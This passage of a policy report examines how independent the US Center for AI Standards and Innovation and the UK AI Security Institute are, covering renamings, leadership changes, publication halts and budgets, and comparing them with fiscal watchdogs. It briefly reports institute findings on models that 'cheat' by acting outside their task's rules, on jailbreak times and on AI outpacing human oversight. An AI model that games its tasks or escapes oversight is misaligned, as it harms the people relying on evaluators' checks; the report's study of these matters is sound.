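At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the unit as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said the centre would now "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure.

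A body responsible for both testing and promoting an industry's products has a reason to hesitate before embarrassing that industry. But the centre seems to have kept testing after its name changed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, cites two unnamed sources who said it was still testing advanced models as it had under Biden.

The third name came from Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order promoting the term, according to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Although minor in itself, the change of vocabulary shows how easily a president can redefine the centre. No law sets out its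 responsibilities, so it lacks the statutory protection that the OBR and the CBO have.

### Voluntary tests on a small budget

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It cannot make a developer submit a model, fix a weakness or delay a release. It depends on voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first made under Biden. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

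According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what the models could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other government agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST also disclosed that the centre and its partners had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements therefore change with government policy, even though companies sign them voluntarily.

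Developers have some control over the centre too. If a company lends it an unreleased model and the centre publishes an embarrassing result, the company may withhold its next model, and the centre would have no legal way to get it. A cautious director might report the problem to the company in private and publish nothing, even if no minister had asked for silence.

The centre's budget is also very small. According to a U.S. House of Representatives (2026) letter asking for full funding, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in its last budget, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. Of that $55 million, $10 million was for the centre, or about half of one percent of NIST's money. Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its funding this year to about $15 million. Its British counterpart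 has several times as much.

### From April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, then replaced him within days. Mitchell's unnamed sources said he was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected someone else. But a June Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that Burns was already days into the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

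Burns had not had time to publish anything as director, so his removal was not a reprisal for an unwelcome finding. If the feud was the reason, the White House was choosing a director partly on the basis of his former employer, which could narrow the range of experts willing to take the job. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

In May the department removed the announcement of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. Unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI.

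Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It asks developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Budd (2026), a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd, sets out who controls the tests of cyber capabilities:

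- The treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring these capabilities.
- They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

The order therefore gave security agencies work that overlapped with the centre's and gave an intelligence chief control over the results. On 9 June the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. This report also relied on unnamed sources. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely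 together, but she did not address the instruction in her published reply.

On 26 June, Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on its findings and that businesses use them to avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd belongs to the president's party and accepted the security concern, so his objection is hard to dismiss as partisan.

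Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head. An unnamed department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

Members of Congress asked more questions in August. Five Democratic senators asked which agencies decided whether the public could use a model, and what part the centre played. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent a letter (Khanna, 2026) asking Lutnick to justify the leadership changes, the removed announcement and the halt to publication. Khanna wrote in one passage that Fall had resigned and in another, citing press reports, that the White House had ousted him. The department has put its version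 on the record. The centre still had no permanent director in November, more than three months after one was promised within a few weeks.

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

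Then, on 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports differ in detail, but one relied partly on a White House official who defended the move and the other on former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. That makes it more likely that the White House was taking closer control. An informal arrangement also leaves no published order for Congress to examine or a court to review.

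### When secrecy protects people

Some test results would help attackers. For example, testers might find a series of requests that makes a popular model write working code to break into hospital computers. If they published the requests before the developer fixed the weakness, anyone could copy them. A criminal could learn which model to try first even from a result without instructions. The US government also has an interest in keeping other countries from learning exactly how well its agencies can test these systems.

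But these dangers do not require the centre to withhold everything. It could publish the score and leave out the method, or delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. It could also give the full report to Congress and a shorter one to the public. The five senators similarly asked for an unclassified reply to their own questions, with a classified annex if necessary.

The administration has not publicly explained why measures like these would be inadequate. Its view of security was also different a year earlier, when Lutnick complained that people had used security as a pretext for restrictions. The two positions may be consistent, because AI models had become much better at cyberattacks in the meantime. The Journal linked the change to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models.

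Some officials suspected a struggle for control. They told the Journal that Cairncross wanted more influence over model testing, and that the order had assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group. Their account makes an independent explanation of the halt more valuable. It does not show that the security argument was insincere, because someone can want more influence and also be right about the danger.

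The Pentagon removed a much older set of reports from public view for similar reasons. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation assesses new weapons, and the law requires the office to post its annual reports online. In 2026 the Pentagon put the whole collection behind a login for people with Defense Department identity cards, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of America's military weaknesses. This concern is reasonable for future reports, but adversaries could already have copied much of the existing material, which had been public for years. The Pentagon had also cut the office's staff by about 74%. The AI centre has no legal duty to publish its reports, and such a duty did not keep the weapons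 reports public.

Critics of the centre's silence say the public has lost an official check on powerful companies. The British institute also tests American models, but the Journal described CAISI as the main US government body that both tested models before release and published information about them. Private evaluators can do similar work, although the Associated Press pointed out that AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

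The companies did not generally want the centre to disappear. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. This suggests that the centre's work was useful, but OpenAI had an interest of its own. Developers may prefer to be tested by a civilian body with no power over releases rather than by security agencies that might delay a product.

### Chinese models in public

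The halt was also less complete than press reports suggest. The centre stopped publishing some assessments but continued to publish at least two about Chinese models. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. On 23 July the centre and the UK AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, which they updated on 12 August.

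The centre's emphasis on Chinese models began before the halt. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It also evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are only a few of the more than 40 evaluations it has completed. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had specifically told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

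This emphasis also had a practical reason. The Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre needs no permission to test them and Z.ai cannot punish it by withholding its next model. American developers, however, lend the centre unreleased models under voluntary agreements. Even a director with no interest in competing with China would find it easier to publish a harsh report on DeepSeek than on OpenAI.

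But publishing mainly about one country's models can mislead the public even if every report is accurate. If the centre tested ten American and ten Chinese models, found a serious weakness in five of each, and published only the Chinese results, readers would see five dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones. Before 2008, the IMF used its Vulnerability Exercise only on emerging economies, which similarly spared powerful countries embarrassment. The centre did at least test the American models, so some officials could see the results.

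CAISI's assessments were not simply propaganda, since they included favourable findings that an office seeking only to discredit Chinese products could have left out. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. In the full report, it also found that the model seemed better able to resist jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, although GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models used for comparison.

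The Kimi K3 assessment also contains a warning about the models that outperformed Kimi. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models already on the market succeeded in six and seven (NIST (2026)). Both are closed-weight models, which users can reach only through their developers. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* correctly presents this kind of result as an American lead, but a model that succeeds seven times out of ten is also more dangerous than one that succeeds once, provided that an attacker can get past its safeguards. Two important caveats are that the simulated network had no active defenders and that ten attempts are a small sample.

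CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model agreed with Communist Party talking points in about 26% of cases in Chinese and 7% in English. In August 2026, Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly dropped this kind of finding from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, despite the instruction in the AI Action Plan. The reported change does not fit the idea that officials wanted only unflattering findings about China, because these findings would have suited the administration's stated policy. The centre may have had too few staff or been concentrating on cyberattacks, or someone may have objected for diplomatic reasons, but there is no clear evidence for any of these explanations.

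### The release decisions of June

In June the government made two decisions about AI models that could have relied on the centre's work. The August letter from the five Democratic senators (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives the dates. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone within hours. The government first cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow jailbreak. It let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

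The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. But Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a contest between people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and business leaders. Much of this account depends on unnamed sources, and officials may have used the centre's technical findings more than the political argument made it appear. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, which is consistent with Transformer's account. But the American centre may have reported its findings privately, so these lists are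 a better measure of public credit than of work done.

These decisions complicate the criticism that political control makes a government too lenient, because officials restricted two models very quickly and the senators worried that the restrictions were arbitrary. Without a public assessment, outsiders could not tell whether the jailbreak justified taking the models away from every customer worldwide, or whether the government was right to lift the restrictions 18 days later. Publishing assessments would help expose excessive responses as well as careless ones.

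The new testing system has done little to fix this. By early August the White House had reportedly met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, but it had not said what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still asking about it on 6 October. The centre has a role in the framework, according to Reuters, and might therefore gain influence over officials in the same year that it stops reporting publicly. If its staff can now speak directly to someone who can delay a release, a private warning may accomplish more than a published report that no one has to act on.

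That is the best argument for bringing the centre closer to the White House. The Associated Press also reported hopes that the move would bring the centre more money and attention. But the officials who hear the private warning will also decide whether to ignore it, and no one outside will know if they do.

### Could the centre ever have warned against the policy?

The policy of both the Biden and Trump administrations was to let companies develop advanced AI with largely voluntary safety commitments. Trump placed much more emphasis on winning the race with China, but neither president gave the centre legal powers, so it was weak before anyone told it to stop publishing.

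On the report's scale of warnings, the centre could publish a bad number, such as the success rate of a cyberattack, as long as its superiors allowed it. It had much less opportunity to report a missed target, because there was no public limit for a model to exceed. The OBR can say that a deficit breaks the chancellor's own rule. The AI centre could do the same only if the government announced a limit, for example that developers must not release a model that completes more than half of a set of simulated attacks. The June order does create a threshold, but security agencies set it, and its purpose is to decide which models count as covered.

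The centre was also poorly placed to compare policies or recommend a different one. An evaluation can show that a model's safeguards fail, but showing that voluntary testing has failed would take evidence from many models and companies. The centre could have collected some of that evidence and reported how often developers fixed the weaknesses it found, how often they released a model before testing was complete, or which companies refused to take part. Congress would have learned from such a report whether the voluntary system worked, and the report would not have revealed how to attack any model. It would also have embarrassed the companies whose cooperation the centre needed and the department that had designed the agreements.

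The same information would now help in checking whether companies keep to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that leading technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reported that Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. The task force was still considering how the government could verify their claims.

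Trump has meanwhile asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. The council's members include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warned this year that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models.

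## The UK AI Security Institute: testing from inside a department

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as the American centre, but it has kept publishing its findings. It has about eight times the centre's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Its legal position is just as weak. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023 without an act of Parliament, and it became a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Because it is part of a ministry and not a separate public body, ministers can rename or move it without asking MPs, and have done both.

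DSIT was also responsible for promoting the AI industry. Its ministers wanted to attract investment and get businesses and public services to use AI, while the institute, in the same department, looked for reasons for caution. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector would all move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government would "unlock the opportunities" of the technology.

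The institute therefore changed departments but kept the same conflict of interest. Suppose the Cabinet Office wants to give every civil servant a chatbot, and AISI finds that the chatbot's safeguards are easy to get around. Publishing the finding would embarrass the department that employs the testers.

### People, money and permission

Parliament has a veto over the OBR's leaders but not over the institute's. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (September 2026) announced that Leung would become the institute's vice-chair and also security adviser to the AI Taskforce. She had already been the prime minister's AI adviser while serving as AISI's chief technology officer. If the Taskforce took her advice and the resulting policy went wrong, the institute would have to criticise its vice-chair's work.

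A senior figure can still publicly disagree with the government. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the institute, warned in July that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. But he was criticising how ministers had arranged their departments, not their AI policy.

Ministers also set the institute's budget. The AI Security Institute put its funding at £66m a year in 2026, and the government promised it another £120m shortly before the October Budget, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times. This is good evidence that ministers valued the work, but it gives the institute no protection against a later government that doesn't.

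The institute also depends on ministers' goodwill to publish, because it has no legal right to release its findings. In practice, it has often published quickly. AISI released its results six days after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in a speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He wanted its scientists to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according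 to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact called this a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations", technology site UKTN reported. Andrew Dudfield, the charity's head of AI, argued that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. A DSIT spokesperson replied that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute.

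It is hard to say who was right, because no law set out the original remit. If the department's account is correct, the institute lost little existing work, but the announcement still discouraged future work. A researcher who suspected that a model gave worse answers to one ethnic group would now know that a minister had said this was someone else's job. Kyle changed the institute's instructions in a speech, without the House of Commons vote that the Treasury needs to change the OBR's.

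Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had a different objection. AISI was about to work with the defence ministry's laboratory while AI companies were preparing their models for national security uses. She welcomed the prospect of more scrutiny but feared that superficial tests would give unsafe systems official approval. She said proper evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". DSIT's press release about the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

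### What AISI has published

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the findings:

- Models' success rate on cyber tasks at apprentice level had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. One model had also completed a task that normally requires up to ten years' experience.
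- Models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier.
- They were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge, and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.
- Testers could get around the safeguards of every system, but in one comparison between generations of models this took about 40 times as long with the newer one.

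The department's summary began with the improvement in safeguards and said that "huge strides" were being made. The same result can also be read more pessimistically. If a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes 40 times as long, it takes almost seven hours. That would deter a casual user but not a criminal group, which needs to succeed only once. The IMF's pre-crisis reports also put real dangers under reassuring headlines, though in this case the department, not the testers, wrote the press release.

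The institute's findings became more worrying in 2026. The *Trends Report* found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction had been doubling roughly every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If models can complete a one-hour task now, in a year they would complete tasks of just under three hours with an eight-month doubling time, or more than five hours with a five-month doubling time.

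AISI also found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter gap matters because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Other research examined models that "cheat" by doing things outside their task or against its rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports the institute's concern that cheating may become more damaging and harder to detect as models improve.

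| Strength of warning | What AISI has published |
|---|---|
| Reporting a bad number | Success rates on cyber tasks, the time needed for a jailbreak, the shrinking lead of closed models |
| Forecasting a missed target | No clear case, though its letter of November 2026 comes close |
| Comparing with an alternative | Comparisons of models and their safeguards, but not of government policies |
| Recommending a change | Advice to developers on fixing weaknesses; international standards that the prime minister has asked it to propose |

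Nearly all of this belongs in the first row. Britain, like the United States, has set no official limit that a model could exceed, so AISI has no missed target to report.

### A warning that the prime minister wanted

In November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave the institute's strongest known warning in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

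This is a forecast of failure, which goes well beyond a test score, and the "current course" includes Britain's reliance on voluntary cooperation. A reader could reasonably conclude that this policy is inadequate. But the passages that Burnham and the press quoted do not criticise British policy or recommend a different one, and neither do the institute's main published findings, which concern models, safeguards and the speed of progress. The institute has left that judgement to parliamentary committees, which have called British policy inadequate.

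There are several possible reasons for this. British civil servants normally tell ministers in private if they think a policy is wrong. The institute also helped the government think about regulation. Antony Declercq, its former head of institutional strategy, led the government's work on designing institutions to regulate AI security, according to RAND's *Antony Declercq*. His team may have given ministers blunt advice that nobody outside government has seen. The institute's leaders may also think that Britain can do little alone about a technology developed mostly in the United States.

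According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon of 30 November, when he was answering questions from senior MPs. He quoted it to support a plan he already favoured, an international agreement on AI under Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its publication therefore doesn't show that AISI could publish a warning that a prime minister disliked. Kyle had told his audience in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and a government with that view might have kept the same letter private.

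### Testing by invitation

AISI depends on AI companies as well as on ministers, because it cannot make a developer hand over a model. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. De Zoete told the chair of a Commons committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an unwelcome finding.

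Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

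On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release, a change he had lobbied for. When a journalist asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome could be (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from telling an American company to keep the model in the United States.

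The government also works with the same companies in other ways. It has a growth agreement with Anthropic, while the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and helps developers make safety decisions. Several of the institute's leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They are hard to replace because few others know how to test these systems, but they may share the companies' assumptions about which risks matter. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF's economists missed the warning signs more because of this kind of groupthink than because of open pressure.

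There is little sign that these ties have made the tests lenient. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. But customers do not always learn which product failed. The Indian Express describes a test in which a chatbot eventually gave dangerous biological information, and the journalists agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. This protects the public from people who would misuse the chatbot and also protects the developer's reputation.

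### Closeness and distance

The best argument for keeping AISI inside government is that officials listen to it. Transformer judged that AISI had more influence across government than the American centre, because it contributes to regulation and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Burnham read out its conclusions to MPs himself and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The OBR's long-term reports have a much stronger legal basis than AISI's work, but governments have answered them with a few pages and little action.

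Being inside government also makes it easier to work with secret information. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director earlier in 2026, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff who can discuss classified threats can test for the attacks that security officials fear, which an outside laboratory would find much harder.

The third advantage is trust. De Zoete credited the institute's "trusted relationships" for its ability to test so many important models. Developers show the institute unreleased products and some of how they make them, partly because it helps them fix weaknesses before the public finds out. When Washington interrupted this access, a British minister could negotiate to restore it, which is help an independent charity would not have had.

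Critics who want more distance can accept all this and still object that the institute's influence depends on the prime minister of the day. Burnham made AI safety a priority, but his successor may prefer the AI Taskforce's work on growth. The institute would then have no legal duty to publish to cite when resisting pressure, and its leaders would owe their posts to people who wanted less bad news.

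An official body can hold confidential discussions with ministers and still publish its findings, as the OBR does under a legal duty. But the OBR also has a legal right to its information. Britain has so far given AISI neither a right to publish nor a right of access. Like the American centre, AISI could lose access to new models by publishing embarrassing results, so a right to publish would work better alongside a right of access.

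### A law promised since 2024

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on the legislation and put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Almost a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised ministers for still not having introduced a bill and proposed making the institute the regulator.

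Burnham's arrival did not immediately change this. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider compulsory pre-release testing if it became necessary (ITPro's *Reports*). But in September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress on the promised bill.

That month the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for new legislation and a single AI regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, pointed out that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that the institute "has no statutory power". Its chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced his own bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence. It lacked the government's support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

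In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and discussed using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). She added that even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services that suffered an attack, not to the company whose model had carried it out.

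In November, the Commons committee that covers business and science made the most detailed proposal. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause dangerous training and block a release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

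This division of work has two advantages over making the institute a regulator. Companies would have less reason to treat its testers as inspectors looking for an offence. And if ministers published limits, AISI could report when a model exceeded one.

The Society for Computers & Law's summaries of the government's January 2025 plan and the committee's report mention no right for AISI to publish without a minister's approval. The government said only that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with developers. An act could strengthen that cooperation and still let the next prime minister decide whether to release the institute's letters.

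## What insulation AI evaluation institutes would need

Some official bodies have lost their independence despite strong legal protection, while others have contradicted their governments for decades with very little protection. The table compares eight official bodies. It leaves out the Greek and American statistics agencies because they measure the past, and Chile's panels because they supply only two numbers and issue no warnings.

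| Body | Who sets the remit | Who appoints its head | Who funds it | Who grants access | Who permits publication | Did it warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, UK | Parliament, and the Treasury through its charter | Chancellor, with MPs' consent | Treasury | Departments, under a legal duty | Nobody, but the chancellor sets forecast dates | Yes, but not in September 2022 |
| CBO, US | Congress | Leaders of Congress | Congress | Federal agencies | Nobody | Yes |
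| CPB, Netherlands | Government | Government | Government | Ministries | Nobody | Yes |
| First Fiscal Council, Hungary | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament | Public bodies, under a legal duty | Nobody | Yes, and Parliament replaced it |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, Canada | Parliament | Government, with both chambers' approval | Parliament | Departments, sometimes slowly | Nobody, unless the post is vacant | Yes |
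| IMF staff | Member governments | Executive Board | Executive Board | Member governments | The member government concerned, for country reports | Rarely about the largest economies |
| AI testing centre, US | Commerce Department and White House | Commerce Department | Congress | Developers, by agreement | Commerce Department and White House | About models, until a partial halt |
| AISI, UK | Ministers | Ministers | Ministers | Developers, by agreement | Ministers | About models and the pace of AI |

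Nearly all of these bodies get their money from politicians, so funding does little to distinguish those that warned from those that did not. Whether they need permission to publish distinguishes them better. The five that need nobody's permission have all criticised their governments' figures or plans, while the other three have been much more reluctant to criticise the policies of the governments they depend on. But these are eight well-known cases, not a random sample, and a government willing to grant a right to publish may also be more tolerant of criticism.

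The AI institutes are the only two that need private companies' permission to see what they examine.

In 2014 the OECD adopted a standard list of protections for fiscal councils, the *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, which contains 22 recommendations. According to the OECD's *IFI good practices*, a review in January 2022 found that countries had applied them widely. This shows that the list is practical, but not that each item works. Seven of the nine protections below are on the list, and the other two are freedom to test alternative policies and a duty on government to reply.

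### Law, tenure and money

The OECD recommends defining a watchdog's tasks in "higher-level legislation". Britain had no such law for AISI, so a minister could narrow its work in a speech. The CBO had one in 2025, so a Senate committee chair who preferred another baseline could not stop it from publishing figures on the one set by law. However, Hungary's parliament got rid of a council with a strong statute in about two months, and the Dutch CPB manages with hardly any statutory protection. A statute mainly forces a government to change the remit in public. An AI institute's statute should define its tasks broadly, for example as testing for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and loss of human control. If it listed only today's known attacks, a minister could say that a new danger was outside the remit.

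The head of an AI institute would also need secure tenure. In 2026 the American centre lost one director within days and the next after three months. The OECD wants the law to specify the length of terms, preferably longer than the electoral cycle, and the grounds for dismissal. It also suggests giving the legislature a role in appointments. The best evidence for legislative consent is the Senate's resistance to E.J. Antoni as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But consent doesn't protect an office while its top post is vacant, and a vacancy stopped Canada's budget office from publishing new reports for weeks. The OECD (2025) advised Northern Ireland's Assembly that appointing successors before incumbents leave is helpful. An AI institute would also need a deputy who takes over automatically, with full power to publish.

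A fixed term may protect evaluators less inside the American executive branch. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) lists *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's decision on the president's power to dismiss a Federal Trade Commissioner, among the rulings that have weakened agencies' independence. Congress could avoid this problem by placing some evaluators in the legislative branch, where the CBO sits, but they would then have to build their own relationships with developers and intelligence agencies.

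The evidence for multi-year funding is thinner. The OECD says only that it "may further enhance" independence. Hungary's government did use funding against the council, but a majority that could abolish the council could also have cancelled a multi-year budget. The budget of the IMF's evaluation office is safe from managers but does not grow, which would be a serious problem for AI testing. The American centre received $10 million in each of the last three financial years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while the models became far more capable. If the cost of a thorough test doubled every year, a fixed budget that paid for 20 tests this year would pay for only five in two years' time. A multi-year settlement should therefore set a minimum and rise with the number and complexity of the models.

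### Choosing what to study and what to publish

The right to start its own studies let the OBR investigate obscure parts of the public finances that officials might have preferred it to ignore. But staff who are busy assessing the government's proposals can make little use of that right. An AI institute could reserve a fifth of its testers' time for work that no minister or company has requested. The testers might use that time to retest models already on the market and count how many of the weaknesses they reported are still there.

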